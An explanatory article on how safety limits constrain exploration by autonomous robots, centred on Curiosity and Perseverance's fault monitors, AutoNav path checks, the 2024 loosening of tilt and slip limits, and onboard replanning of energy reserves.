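# Safety limits and exploration in autonomous robots

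## What limits does a robot explorer work under, and why can they stop it exploring?

A robot explorer, such as a rover on Mars, an uncrewed submarine under an ice shelf or a drone in an unmapped cave, takes measurements in places people cannot easily reach. Its safety constraints, or limits, are conditions it must not violate, such as a maximum tilt, a minimum battery charge or a minimum distance from a boulder. If the limits are too loose, the robot can be lost. An over-tight limit forbids actions that would have been safe and useful, so the robot sits idle or turns back from ground it could have crossed, and makes fewer observations.

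### What remoteness changes

A driver on Earth would see a Mars rover's pictures too late to stop it before an obstacle. A radio signal takes about 4 minutes to travel between the planets at their closest and about 24 minutes at their farthest, according to NASA's *Space Communications*, and the reply takes just as long. NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012, drives at no more than 4.2 centimetres per second. At that speed, it would travel about 20 to 120 metres between sending a picture and receiving a command to stop.

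In practice the gap is even longer. Biesiadecki notes that operators of the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers typically sent commands at most once per day. They therefore had to send a day's drive as a complete sequence of instructions, and anything that protected the rover during the drive had to be in that sequence or already on board.

Under ice, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot surface when something fails, communication is limited or absent, and acoustic tracking works poorly, according to Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*. If the vehicle breaks down, its operators probably lose both the machine and the data that would have explained the breakdown. A distress signal may not help, as Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice* shows with a mission beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. The emergency beacon of Autosub-2 was received,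 but the vehicle was about 14 kilometres from the ice edge and never came back.

Nobody can reach a rover on Mars to free or repair it either. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, notes that the rover Opportunity dug itself in on sol 446 (a sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes) and stayed stuck for five weeks. When Curiosity's wheels began to show damage, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers for NASA, could not replace them. Instead they sent a software patch that adjusts the speed of each wheel to the terrain, and looked for gentler ground. Operators tend to set cautious limits mainly because losing a rover ends the mission, while a postponed drive can usually be done another day.

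### The layers of protection

JPL's rover planners set the outermost layer of limits before each drive, after studying images of the route. These limits can apply to the whole drive or to single legs of it. The planners run the drive in a simulator that places a model of the rover on a 3D reconstruction of the ground, note the steepest tilt and the largest suspension angles, and typically set the limits slightly above those values. They also draw keep-out zones around known hazards, such as sand, and keep-in zones that mark a safe corridor.

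Limits chosen in this way can be far below what would topple the rover. Rankin and colleagues report that for Curiosity's drive on sol 472, the simulation predicted a tilt of at most 8 degrees and the planners set the limit at 12. The rover stopped when it reached 12.3 degrees, although its general tilt limit is 30 degrees and it has since driven at more than 25. The stop still showed that the ground or the rover's position on it differed from the plan, so a limit this close to the prediction helps check the plan as well as prevent a fall.

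The planners can anticipate only the terrain their images show. Waypoints, the intermediate goals along a route, are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. In December 2025 JPL let a system based on Anthropic's AI model Claude choose the waypoints for two drives of Perseverance, Curiosity's successor. Engineers first tested the instructions on the rover's full-scale twin on Earth, and on Mars the rover's own navigation software still did the driving.

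That software, AutoNav, maps the terrain ahead and picks a path around hazards. On Curiosity it converts stereo images into a map of the surrounding 10 by 10 metres, divided into cells 40 centimetres square. It evaluates a set of short arcs across the map, drives a safe one that leads towards the goal, then updates the map. If no arc passes the safety test, the drive ends. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows a drive in July 2023 on which Perseverance steered around a rock 35 centimetres across. Planners can also choose a more restricted mode in which the rover checks the terrain but stops at a hazard instead of steering around it, for instance to keep it from straying onto rocks that would wear its wheels.

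Prediction can fail, especially on sand that looks firm, so rovers also use fault monitors. Eight times a second during a drive, Curiosity's software compares readings such as tilt and suspension angles with their limits. If a reading crosses its limit, or the rover cannot complete a command, the software automatically interrupts the command. This interruption is called a fault. Later driving commands fail without turning the wheels until someone on Earth, or in a few cases the command sequence itself, clears the fault. The same quantity can have both a predictive and a reactive limit. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes one tilt limit that Perseverance uses for choosing paths and a higher one for halting.

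Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that produces no forward motion, and high slip can mean the wheels are digging in. Curiosity measures slip separately, using visual odometry, which tracks features between camera images to work out how far the rover has moved. Its usual limits are 60 percent slip on a single measurement or 40 percent on two in a row. Each measurement takes 47 seconds on average, about twice as long as driving a metre at full speed. In its most careful mode, the rover takes a measurement about every metre. In a quicker mode it checks only every 20 metres, a distance the team chose by considering how deep it was willing to bury the wheels.

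A spacecraft or robot can also fall back to safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops its work, protects itself and waits for instructions. Curiosity missed three planned drives for this reason in its first seven years. Faults disrupted far more drives. They ended 116 of 738 attempted drives early or kept them from starting, although the rover still covered 91.7 percent of the distance planned for them. Operators cleared 81 percent of the resulting stops within one or two sols (Martian days).

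### What the limits protect

Many limits guard against dangers other than tipping over or getting stuck, such as damage to instruments. Curiosity will not begin a drive if its arm is not stowed, its arm camera's lens cover is open or one of its onboard laboratories is in use. Perseverance, which carries an arm, a drill, a mast and a movable antenna, needs similar care. According to NASA's *How the Rover Averts Collisions and Zaps*, an unintended collision between a moving part and the rover's body or the ground could cause irreparable damage.

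Other limits protect work that is still years away. Perseverance's motors can suffer "hard-brakes", in which a brake closes while the motor is still turning too fast, and the mission allows each driving or steering motor five of these in its lifetime. By sol 1052, one steering motor had suffered three within 156 sols. Verma and colleagues report that the team stopped driving, traced the cause to the way pairs of motors share a brake circuit, changed nine settings and resumed on sol 1066. The rover could presumably have driven on the next morning, but the team gave up two weeks of driving to preserve its mobility for later, including a possible part in bringing samples back to Earth. Perseverance also has a limited supply of nitrogen for blowing dust off rock. The tank held 172.8 grams at launch, and cleaning one freshly ground patch takes a little over half a gram, so each use leaves less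 for later targets.

### The two errors of a threshold

Planners cannot write a limit that keeps a robot off all dangerous ground and lets it cross everything else, because neither they nor the software can tell in advance exactly which ground is dangerous. Instead, they estimate slope, step height or likely slip, and set a threshold on the estimate. Ground can look safer or more dangerous than it is, so any threshold will tend to allow some hazards and rule out some passable ground.

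AutoNav's treatment of a ridge on Curiosity's sol 677 shows how the second error can arise. To protect the wheels, which are 50 centimetres in diameter, the team had set the software to treat ground as impassable if it detected a height difference of 20 centimetres anywhere within a disc 2.6 metres across. The software classed the ridge as impassable and turned the rover sharply to avoid it, but the rover was then too close to continue, and the drive ended 36.8 metres short of the goal. Rankin and colleagues attribute the ridge's classification to the conservative settings. Nobody found out whether crossing it would have harmed the wheels. Such evidence is typically missing because the rover never drives on the ground it avoids, whereas a missed hazard shows up in the data as a spinning wheel.

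Suppose the terrain around a rover has 1,000 path segments, and 10 of them would trap it. With a strict safety threshold, the rover avoids all 10 traps but also 300 passable segments. With a looser threshold, it avoids 9 of the traps and 50 passable segments.

| Rule | Traps refused | Passable segments refused | Segments left | Traps left | Chance of a trap in 200 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
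| No rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | about 87% |
| Looser threshold | 9 | 50 | 941 | 1 | about 19% |
| Strict threshold | 10 | 300 | 690 | 0 | 0% |

The looser rule opens 250 more passable segments and lets through one trap, so the risk on any one accepted segment is only 1 in 941. But a rover drives many segments. If each carries the same independent risk, the chance of getting through 200 of them is (940/941)^200, or about 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent chance of getting trapped. Over 500 segments, the chance of getting trapped rises to 41 percent. To hold the risk over 200 segments to 1 percent, the planners would need a rule that admits no more than about one trap in every 20,000 accepted segments.

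Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while better sensing can reduce both. If a sharper camera let the planners refuse all 10 traps and only 50 passable segments, the rover would have 940 segments left, none of them traps.

On sol 521, the Perseverance rover halted a routine arm movement because a force sensor registered an unexpected load of 93 newtons, which would normally mean that the arm had hit something. The arm was well clear of every obstacle, so this was a false stop, a halt triggered when there was no real danger. Verma and colleagues trace it to a large temperature difference between parts of the arm, drift in the sensor since its calibration on Earth three years before, and temperatures below the calibrated range. The team recalibrated the sensor with measurements made on Mars, and with the new calibration the loads from sol 521 fall well within the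 limits. A higher force limit would also have prevented the stop, but it would have slowed the rover's reaction to a real collision.

### Describing the problem exactly

Research on safe exploration often describes the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. For example, a rover on flat bedrock might have to reach an outcrop, either straight up a short sandy ramp or by a longer route around the side over firm ground. The state is the rover's position and battery charge. The actions are to climb the ramp, take the detour, or stay and recharge. Each attempt at the ramp might carry a 1 percent chance of getting permanently stuck in the sand. The reward comes from reaching the outcrop or seeing new ground.

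A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. This rover's policy might be to take the detour if it has at least 60 percent charge, and otherwise to stay and recharge. The safe set is the set of states the rover currently has grounds to treat as safe. Here, those are the states in which it has enough charge and is on the bedrock or the detour, which the cameras have shown to be firm. Even if the sand on the ramp would hold, the ramp stays outside the safe set until there is evidence that it would.

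A margin is the gap kept between a limit, or a planned use of time or energy, and the point where harm or shortage would begin. If a rover needs 30 percent charge to survive the night and the planners set the minimum at 40, the margin is 10 points. The rover must then have at least 60 percent charge to start a detour that uses 20 points. When it has between 50 and 60 percent, it waits, even though it could make the trip and survive the night.

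Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, observe that a robot can often stay safe by staying still, but may then fail to complete its task. They use two estimates of which ground is safe. The pessimistic estimate includes only places that are safe under the worst plausible reading of the measurements, and the optimistic one includes every place that might still be safe. The ramp is only in the optimistic estimate. A robot that keeps to the pessimistic estimate will rarely come to harm, but it will reach the ramp only if measurements taken from safe ground add the ramp to that estimate.

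A list of safe places does not fully describe safety. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, construct a small example in which two policies pass through the same state. One keeps repeating a risky action and is certain to end in a state with no exit, while the other gets home with a probability of 0.8. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, because it depends on how often the robot takes a risk as well as on where it goes. If a rover has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck each time it climbs the sandy ramp, fifty attempts raise its chance of getting stuck at least once to about 40 percent. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety in terms of recoverability, the ability to get back from a state to a known safe one.

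Margins can also grow during a drive. As Perseverance travels, its estimate of its own position becomes less certain, so the software enlarges the forbidden areas on its map and shrinks the permitted ones. On one 655-metre drive, Universe Today reports, the uncertainty grew to almost 33 metres. Eventually the forbidden areas block every route and the drive ends, possibly on ground no worse than the rover has already crossed. JPL has developed a method that matches the rover's panoramas with maps made from orbit. According to Verma and colleagues, it can reduce the uncertainty to 1 or 2 metres, which reopens those routes without changing the limits on slope or obstacles.

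## What did over-tight driving limits cost Perseverance, and how were they loosened?

Even when a rover knows its position well, it still needs a path that passes its terrain checks. In March 2024 Perseverance reached ground where AutoNav repeatedly found no such path. For two months people instead planned its drives from images, and the average drive was about a third as long as an AutoNav drive. The team then raised several limits, some of which had more margin than the rover needed. On the steeper slopes that followed, loose sand became the main obstacle.

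### How AutoNav accepts or rejects a path

Perseverance's AutoNav uses a path planner called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes its planning cycle, which starts with a pair of stereo images. The software converts the differences between the images into 3D points, sorts the points into a grid and averages the heights in each cell to make a height map centred on the rover.

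ENav uses the height map to build a coarser map of a larger area and assigns each cell a cost. Steeper, rougher or slower ground gets a higher cost. A cell gets an infinite cost, which rules it out, if its tilt is extreme or it violates a keep-in or keep-out zone. Ground the cameras have not yet seen gets a higher cost than known flat ground but is not ruled out.

The software then lists candidate paths. The rover cannot steer while it drives, so each path combines a turn on the spot with arcs of constant curvature. The default settings of the 2020 simulations allowed 14 turns (including no turn), 11 choices for a first 3-metre arc and 11 for a second. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead. ENav ranks them by driving time, a penalty for the ground they cross and an estimated penalty for getting from their end to the goal.

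After ranking the paths, ENav checks their safety separately with Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE, starting with the lowest-cost path. At regular intervals along the path, ACE finds the lowest and highest ground each wheel might touch. It then calculates how far the rover could tilt, how far its suspension could bend and how close its belly could come to the ground. If any of these values breaks its limit, the whole path gets an infinite cost. ENav checks more candidates until it reaches a set threshold, then picks the lowest-cost path that passed. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, before the cycle repeats with new images. If no candidate passes, the drive ends with a fault called NO PATH.

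The flight computer is slow, and predicting exactly how a six-wheeled rover settles on uneven ground takes many rounds of calculation. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) describes how ACE instead assumes the combination of wheel heights that gives the worst result. If the height map is right, the real tilt cannot exceed the calculated one, but ACE will also reject some paths the rover could have driven.

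Suppose a vehicle's left and right wheels are 2 metres apart, and rubble could hold each wheel anywhere between 0 and 20 centimetres above the slope. In the worst case, one side is 20 centimetres higher than the other, which adds almost 6 degrees of tilt. On a 12-degree slope, the calculated tilt would be about 18 degrees, so a 16-degree limit would rule out the path even if the vehicle would actually tilt by only 13 degrees.

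The order in which ENav checks paths also matters. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares the rover's computing power to that of an iMac G3 from the late 1990s. One ACE evaluation takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds, and checking every candidate path in full would take more than three minutes. If ENav has not found a path by the time the rover finishes its current movement, it has to stop and wait. Simulations predicted such stops in 20 percent of planning cycles on complex terrain.

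Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which ground ACE would reject, and used its predictions only to rank the paths. The chosen path still had to pass ACE's check. In simulation, the better ranking reduced computing time and shortened detours without changing the safety limits.

### The four drive modes

Rover planners decide how much of this machinery a drive uses. *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues' account of operations from September 2024 to December 2025, gives the distance driven in each mode up to sol 1710.

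| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the terrain and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| GUARDED | Maps the terrain but stops at a hazard | 0.6% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its terrain map shows | 23.4% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones without using a terrain map | 0% |

In UNGUARDED mode, the planners have to judge the ground from images beforehand, which limits how far they can send the rover. The farthest it has driven in one sol in this mode is 93 metres, compared with 403 metres in AVOID_ALL.

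On Curiosity, hazard avoidance made driving much slower because the rover had to stop to compute each step. Perseverance has a second computer that processes images while the rover drives. The rover averages about 93 metres an hour with hazard avoidance on (AVOID_ALL) and 82 with it off (UNGUARDED), so planners have little reason to switch it off as long as AutoNav can find a path.

### Where the 16-degree limit came from

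When Perseverance landed in February 2021, AutoNav could not choose a path with a tilt above 16 degrees. Maimone and colleagues trace this limit to the worst driving performance of "Scarecrow", a test version of Curiosity, in pure sand dunes. Sand gives wheels little grip, so a slope that is safe in pure sand should be safe on most other ground.

On firmer ground, the 16-degree limit left a lot of margin. On sol 700, at the foot of an ancient river delta, Perseverance reached a tilt of 25.4 degrees. Engineers therefore seem to have based the limit on the traction they could count on in the worst soil, not on the angle at which the rover would tip over.

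For three years this caution had little effect, because the floor of Jezero Crater is mostly flat. In March 2022 the mission set out for the delta, more than 5 kilometres away, and cut back on science to get there quickly (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). The rover covered about 5 kilometres in 24 sols of driving, and 95 percent of that month's driving was autonomous, according to IEEE Spectrum.

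In 2023 AutoNav, still on its original settings, also drove the rover through Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* estimates that the crossing took about a third of the time other Mars rovers would have needed.

### Two months without AutoNav

On sol 1096 (20 March 2024), while driving to a target called Bright Angel, Perseverance entered ground with more rocks and steeper slopes. Several drives ended in NO PATH faults, which Verma and colleagues attribute to AutoNav's conservative settings. The planners had no easy detour because tall sand ripples filled the river valley to the north for the next kilometre. They began planning the drives themselves, sending the rover only as far each sol as they could safely see.

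Between sols 1096 and 1159, 35 drives averaged 42.89 metres per sol. The 143 AutoNav drives averaged 129.59 metres, with a standard deviation of 81 metres.

By a rough estimate from these averages, the limits added about 22 driving sols. The 35 drives, at 42.89 metres each, total 1.5 kilometres, while Verma and colleagues put the distance driven this way at 1.7 kilometres. At the AutoNav average, the rover would have covered that distance in 12 or 13 drives.

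The real loss was probably smaller, because the AutoNav average includes long runs over the flat crater floor, and rocky slopes would have been slower to cross under any limits. Planners presumably also pick AutoNav when they want a long drive, which raises its average further.

The tilt limit cannot explain the whole delay either. The team raised it to 20 degrees on sol 1124, but human-planned drives continued for another five weeks, until the rover reached flat ground in the valley. Maimone and colleagues name the density of rocks as a second possible cause.

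The team treats most NO PATH faults as normal, because the rover has usually avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. A fault alone therefore does not show that a limit is too tight. But in this case planners went on to drive the rover through the area for two months, so passable routes existed, even if they were not always the ones AutoNav had considered.

The delay postponed the science but does not seem to have prevented it. The planners found a way down into the valley at an earlier point on the route than they had intended, and AutoNav worked again once the rover was there. Nine drives averaging 124.8 metres per sol brought Perseverance to the Bright Angel area on sol 1182.

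By sol 1219, Perseverance had examined Cheyava Falls, a rock whose sample contains a possible sign of ancient microbial life. Steven Lee, the rover's project manager, thinks this discovery is almost certainly its biggest achievement, according to The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*.

### How the team loosened the limits

In April 2024 JPL formed the AutoNav Roundtable, a group of rover planners, analysts of driving data and engineers who had originally developed ENav. They went through every earlier fault related to AutoNav, collected images of the difficult terrain, reviewed the settings and restored a simulator left over from ENav's development. These are the main limits under review:

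| Limit | Before | After | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt allowed when choosing a path | 16° | 20° (sol 1124), then 24° (sol 1246) | Settings review; thousands of simulated drives before the change to 24° |
| Clearance under the belly | 25 cm | 20 cm | Review found the extra 5 cm unnecessary |
| Average current across the drive motors | 1 A | 2 A | Settings review |
| Slip at which an AutoNav drive halts | 60% | Up to 80% | Slip measured on the local terrain |
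| Measured tilt at which the rover halts | 25° | 25° | Left unchanged |

The simulations were Monte Carlo studies, in which engineers run the navigation software on many terrains with different slopes and rock densities and count how often it succeeds. In the version Abcouwer and colleagues used, the rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. A run failed if the software found no path, took too long or let the rover violate a safety limit.

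Such studies can cover far more slopes than a team could try on Mars, but the number of runs limits how low a violation rate they can establish. If 3,000 simulated drives produced no violations, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. That estimate would apply only to terrain that behaves like the simulated terrain.

The new settings let AutoNav choose steeper paths, but the rover would still halt at a measured tilt of 25 degrees, as before. Keeping that limit was an important part of the argument for the change. Verma and colleagues conclude that the change did not increase the risk to the vehicle.

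That is a good argument about toppling but a weaker one about sand, because wheels usually slip more on steeper slopes and a tilt monitor does not stop them from digging in. The gap between the predicted and measured limits also shrank from 9 degrees to 1, so a smaller prediction error can now end a drive.

Perseverance began climbing towards the crater rim in August 2024. The first uphill drive, on sol 1244, and the one after it both stopped with NO PATH faults under the 20-degree limit. The team raised the limit to 24 degrees on sol 1246, and there were no more NO PATH faults in the period Verma and colleagues cover. However, four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the rover slipped too much in loose sand.

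Some fixes needed new software, which Perseverance has used since sol 1588 (8 August 2025). The software contains 14 changes to mobility, 12 of them to ENav. JPL kept some of its features switched off until engineers could finish testing them.

One aim was to reduce turning on the spot, which swings each corner wheel through about 90 degrees in total. On sols 896 and 897, wheels had jammed against mostly buried rocks during such turns. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* quotes Mark Maimone, deputy head of the team that operates the rover, as saying the newest software makes Perseverance "steer less and roll more".

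### Slip tables and the climb up Summerland Trail

ENav looks up the expected slip for each tilt in a table, then uses it to calculate a box around all the places where a wheel might end up after the next metre or so. More expected slip makes the box larger, and so more likely to include a rock or a hole.

The size of the boxes affects the calculated wheel drop and belly clearance, two of the most common reasons for NO PATH faults. So if the table overestimates slip, AutoNav will reject good paths even when its tilt and clearance limits are reasonable.

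Until autumn 2024, Perseverance used a single table for all terrain, based on Curiosity's drives and on tests with Perseverance's twin on Earth. The team then gave it several tables. When the rover enters a stretch of uniform ground, the team compares the slip it measures there with the tables and selects the one that fits. Where the rover slips less than the default table predicts, the boxes shrink and more paths pass.

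On looser ground, the boxes are larger, so AutoNav must leave more room around the wheels, but the team can raise the slip at which it halts from 60 percent to as much as 80. At 60 percent slip, the wheels turn through 2.5 metres for each metre the rover advances, and at 80 percent they turn through 5 metres. The trade-off works best on steep slopes with few rocks, where larger boxes rule out few routes.

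Perseverance first used these tables on Summerland Trail, a hill with slopes that began at 15 to 20 degrees. It climbed the hill between sols 1283 and 1305, in September and October 2024. (Maimone and colleagues print the year as 2025, but the sol numbers correspond to 2024.)

The route planners had expected an easy climb, because the slope was moderate and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. The soil turned out to be much looser, and many drives ended in faults even with the higher slip limits.

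The planners noticed rocks poking through the soil on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the wheels would grip better there. To reach that side, they tried driving the rover across the slope, then driving it backwards, and finally doing both at once. From there, it got to the top. Higher limits helped on Summerland Trail, but the rover also needed a different route and different ways of driving.

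### The drive on sol 1347

Further up, on Lookout Hill, the firm ground was so featureless that visual odometry had almost nothing to track. It failed 34 times over 75 metres, during three drives on sols 1339, 1342 and 1347. The first two drives ended in faults. Those 34 failures made up 42 percent of the mission's total up to sol 1710, although the method has worked in 99.83 percent of attempts overall.

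When a visual odometry measurement fails, the rover has no slip reading. It may not be slipping, but its wheels could be digging in unnoticed. For sol 1347 (3 December 2024), the planners switched off the usual fault for failed measurements and wrote their own rule into the commands, requiring visual odometry to succeed at least once every 20 metres.

The planners accepted this for two reasons. According to the rover's mechanical design specifications, it can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without moving forward, which limited the harm that unnoticed slip could do. The ground had also been firm on the previous sols, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in. The planners could not have relied on the second reason on Summerland Trail, where the soil gave way under the wheels.

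The measurements kept failing over the first 26 metres, then returned to normal once the rover reached ground with more visible detail. One uneventful drive is weak evidence that the looser rule was safe, since a rover on firm ground would probably have finished the drive safely under any rule. The specification and the earlier drives are better evidence, and the planners had both before they sent the commands.

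Perseverance's team had already used a similar approach when choosing rocks to grind with the drill on the rover's arm. Planners used to require 99.7 percent confidence in where the drill would touch down. In 2024 they lowered this to 87 percent, but only for checks where an error would result in a false stop, a shallow grind or a spot unsuitable for the instruments. They kept 99.7 percent for checks that protected the hardware.

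The change, together with a tool that automated most of the checks, cut the work from three planning cycles to two. One grind, on sol 1151, fit into a gap in the schedule, whereas the old procedure would have taken sols away from driving. The team completed six grinds this way by sol 1256 without a false stop. That is a small sample. Even with a 13 percent chance of trouble on each attempt, six in a row would go well about 43 percent of the time.

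### When stopping was right

The two-week halt to protect the steering motors from hard-brakes came in February 2024, the month before AutoNav's difficulties began. At the rate hard-brakes had been occurring, the worst-affected motor would have reached its lifetime limit within about another 150 sols. By comparison, Curiosity's driving and steering motors had a total of three hard-brakes in 2,531 sols.

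The hard-brakes began when a wheel jammed against a rock. Its steering motor stalled, but the shared circuit kept the brake open until a second motor had stopped. Meanwhile, the strained motor began to spin backwards, and it was turning at speed when the brake closed.

The team raised the current that triggers a high-current fault and shortened the time the current has to stay high. The fault now interrupts the motor before it counts as stalled, and the software slows the motor under control. After driving resumed, the rover recorded several of these faults where the old settings would probably have led to a hard-brake, which is good evidence that the two weeks were worthwhile.

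The repair had a side effect. After the climb up Summerland Trail, the steering motors produced a series of high-current faults on easy ground, with no sign that the wheels had hit anything. Maimone and colleagues trace the faults to the new settings. The software had stopped tracking the motors' movement after releasing them, so it drove them poorly when they restarted. The team fixed this by lengthening the tracking time to 120 seconds.

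Although the tilt limit based on Curiosity's test rover was too strict, engineers found that the brake timing taken from Curiosity was too short. On sol 1108 a steering motor turned about another 100 degrees after the software assumed its brake had closed. The software waited 110 milliseconds for the brakes, but tests with the rover's twin showed that they could take longer than the limit engineers had set for Curiosity. From sol 1213 the software waited 250 milliseconds.

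At Midtoya, on the western side of the crater rim, the rover had to give up on reaching an area of bedrock that the science team wanted to examine. The way there led over very sandy slopes of around 20 degrees. Midtoya had more rocks than Summerland Trail, but they were small and loose, so they offered no firmer route. Slip exceeded 94 percent, so the wheels turned through more than 16 metres for every metre gained.

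Even the loosest setting, 80 percent, would have stopped an AutoNav drive on such ground. Spirit, an earlier Mars rover, had become permanently stuck in sand. The mission gave up the bedrock at Midtoya rather than risk losing the rover's mobility, and the science team chose other targets.

### The distance record and the share driven autonomously

On sol 1540 (19 June 2025), Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest distance any rover has covered on Mars in one sol. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the duration as about 4 hours and 24 minutes. AutoNav avoided hazards for all but 8 or 9 metres of the drive. The operators allowed more driving time by starting as soon as the motors were warm enough and by working out how late the rover could drive before the low sun shone into its cameras.

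On 11 October 2026 Perseverance's total reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking the rover Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres for the longest drive on another world, according to *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself* (Farkas, 2026). Opportunity took almost 15 years to set its record, and Perseverance took about five and a half to break it. NASA originally expected Perseverance to drive about 20 kilometres and has now extended the mission to the end of 2028, according to CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*.

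The looser limits can explain only part of this record. By sol 1265, three weeks after the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees, Perseverance had covered almost 30 kilometres, about two thirds of the record distance. It had driven most of that with the original settings. Fast image processing and long drives between science stops probably contributed more than the looser limits did.

NASA says Perseverance has driven about 90 percent of its distance autonomously, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. The 90 percent includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth regardless of what the map showed. Up to sol 1265, such drives made up about 15 percent of the distance, while AutoNav steered around hazards for 75 percent. People chose the waypoints, except on two drives in December 2025 that JPL planned with an AI model.

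Under the new limits, Perseverance used AVOID_ALL for about 78 percent of the 12.2 kilometres it drove between sols 1265 and 1710, when it climbed the crater rim and continued beyond it. AutoNav chose the path for a slightly larger share of the distance than it had on the way to the rim, even though the ground was steeper and sandier.

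## How much exploration is lost to reserves of time and energy?

A drive that passes every terrain check still has to fit within the time and battery charge available that sol. Planners on Earth estimate both in advance, and they estimate high because draining the battery is far worse than leaving an hour unused. Curiosity, and Perseverance until October 2023, had little way to use the leftover time and energy. Perseverance now has software that reschedules its work during the sol. Published estimates of the gain are around 10 percent, though they use different comparisons.

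### The fixed master sequence

Before this change, every Mars rover mission ran each sol from a master sequence, a list of commands that fixes when the rover wakes, warms its motors, starts each activity and goes back to sleep. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that the master sequence starts smaller sequences, which carry out the activities. The master sequence keeps to the planned times even when an activity finishes early.

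Planners find it hard to predict how long an activity will take and how cold the hardware will be. Motors must be warm before they turn, so they need a longer warm-up on a cold morning, which uses more energy. Just staying awake uses more power than Perseverance's nuclear generator supplies, so the rover sleeps for part of the Martian day to save energy. To keep the battery from running too low and the motors from starting cold, the planners took a pessimistic estimate for each activity and added a margin.

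Giving each activity its own margin reserves more time than sharing one margin across the plan. Suppose a plan contains four activities, and each needs 20 minutes of margin to be almost certain of finishing on time. A fixed sequence reserves 80 minutes. If the overruns are independent, they will rarely all happen on the same sol, so one shared reserve of about 40 minutes (20 × √4) would give roughly the same assurance for the whole plan. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a cold sol lengthens every warm-up at once.

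JPL engineers measured the effect in a 2016 case study of Curiosity's campaigns. According to Parjan and Gaines, activities under-ran their allocations by 28 percent on average. Planners could not have cut every allocation by 28 percent, because that figure is an average and many activities would have overrun. To recover the unused time safely, the rover has to measure during the sol how long each activity took.

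Reserves can also keep work out of a plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) quotes an operations report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when a forecast showed that the planned work would take the battery below its minimum. The planners dropped an operation to empty a sample out of CheMin, the onboard mineral laboratory, and cut back the rover's weather measurements.

### A drive that ends an hour early

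Suppose a rover starts driving at 11:00. The planners expect the drive to take 2 hours and add 30 minutes of margin, so the master sequence schedules the images that follow for 13:30. The drive ends at 12:30, after 90 minutes, and the rover stays awake and idle for an hour. Half of that hour is the margin, and the other half comes from overestimating the drive time.

A rover that can replan takes the images at 12:30. It can then sleep an hour earlier than planned, or do extra work if the battery allows. Say the battery holds 1,400 watt-hours at 11:00 and must never fall below 800. Driving uses 200 watt-hours per hour, the images use 50, and an optional panorama uses 100.

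| | Forecast from Earth | Measured on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| End of the time set aside for the drive | 13:30 | 12:30 |
| Charge at that point | 900 Wh | 1,100 Wh |
| Charge after the images | 850 Wh | 1,050 Wh |
| Charge after the panorama | 750 Wh | 950 Wh |
| Minimum charge | 800 Wh | 800 Wh |
| Panorama | Refused | Allowed |

The minimum is 800 watt-hours in both columns. According to the forecast, the panorama would leave the battery 50 watt-hours below the minimum. According to the charge measured after the drive, it would leave the battery 150 watt-hours above the minimum. If the drive had been hard and used 550 watt-hours, the battery would have held 850 watt-hours. The rover could then have taken the images without going below the minimum, but not the panorama.

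Replanning therefore leaves the limit unchanged but shrinks the margin planners needed for uncertainty about the drive. The rover still needs a margin for later activities. At 12:30 the drive's energy use is known, but the rover still has to predict how much the images, the panorama and the night's heating will use. The charge reading can also be slightly wrong.

### How the On Board Planner builds a schedule

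Perseverance's On Board Planner took over from the master sequence on 5 October 2023. The operations team sends it a file of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority, a predicted duration and energy use, and a time window in which it may run. The team can make one activity depend on another, so that the rover takes post-drive images only after the drive has finished. The team can also mark activities as optional, to run only if time and energy are left, and can let a drive continue until the battery reaches a set charge.

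The planner begins each schedule with the rover's current estimate of its battery charge and projects the charge forwards through the planned activities, heating and sleep. Then it takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it removes from the permitted window every start time that would break a dependency, exceed the peak power limit or take the projected charge below the minimum. It schedules the activity at one of the remaining times. This is a greedy algorithm without backtracking, meaning that it never moves an activity it has already placed.

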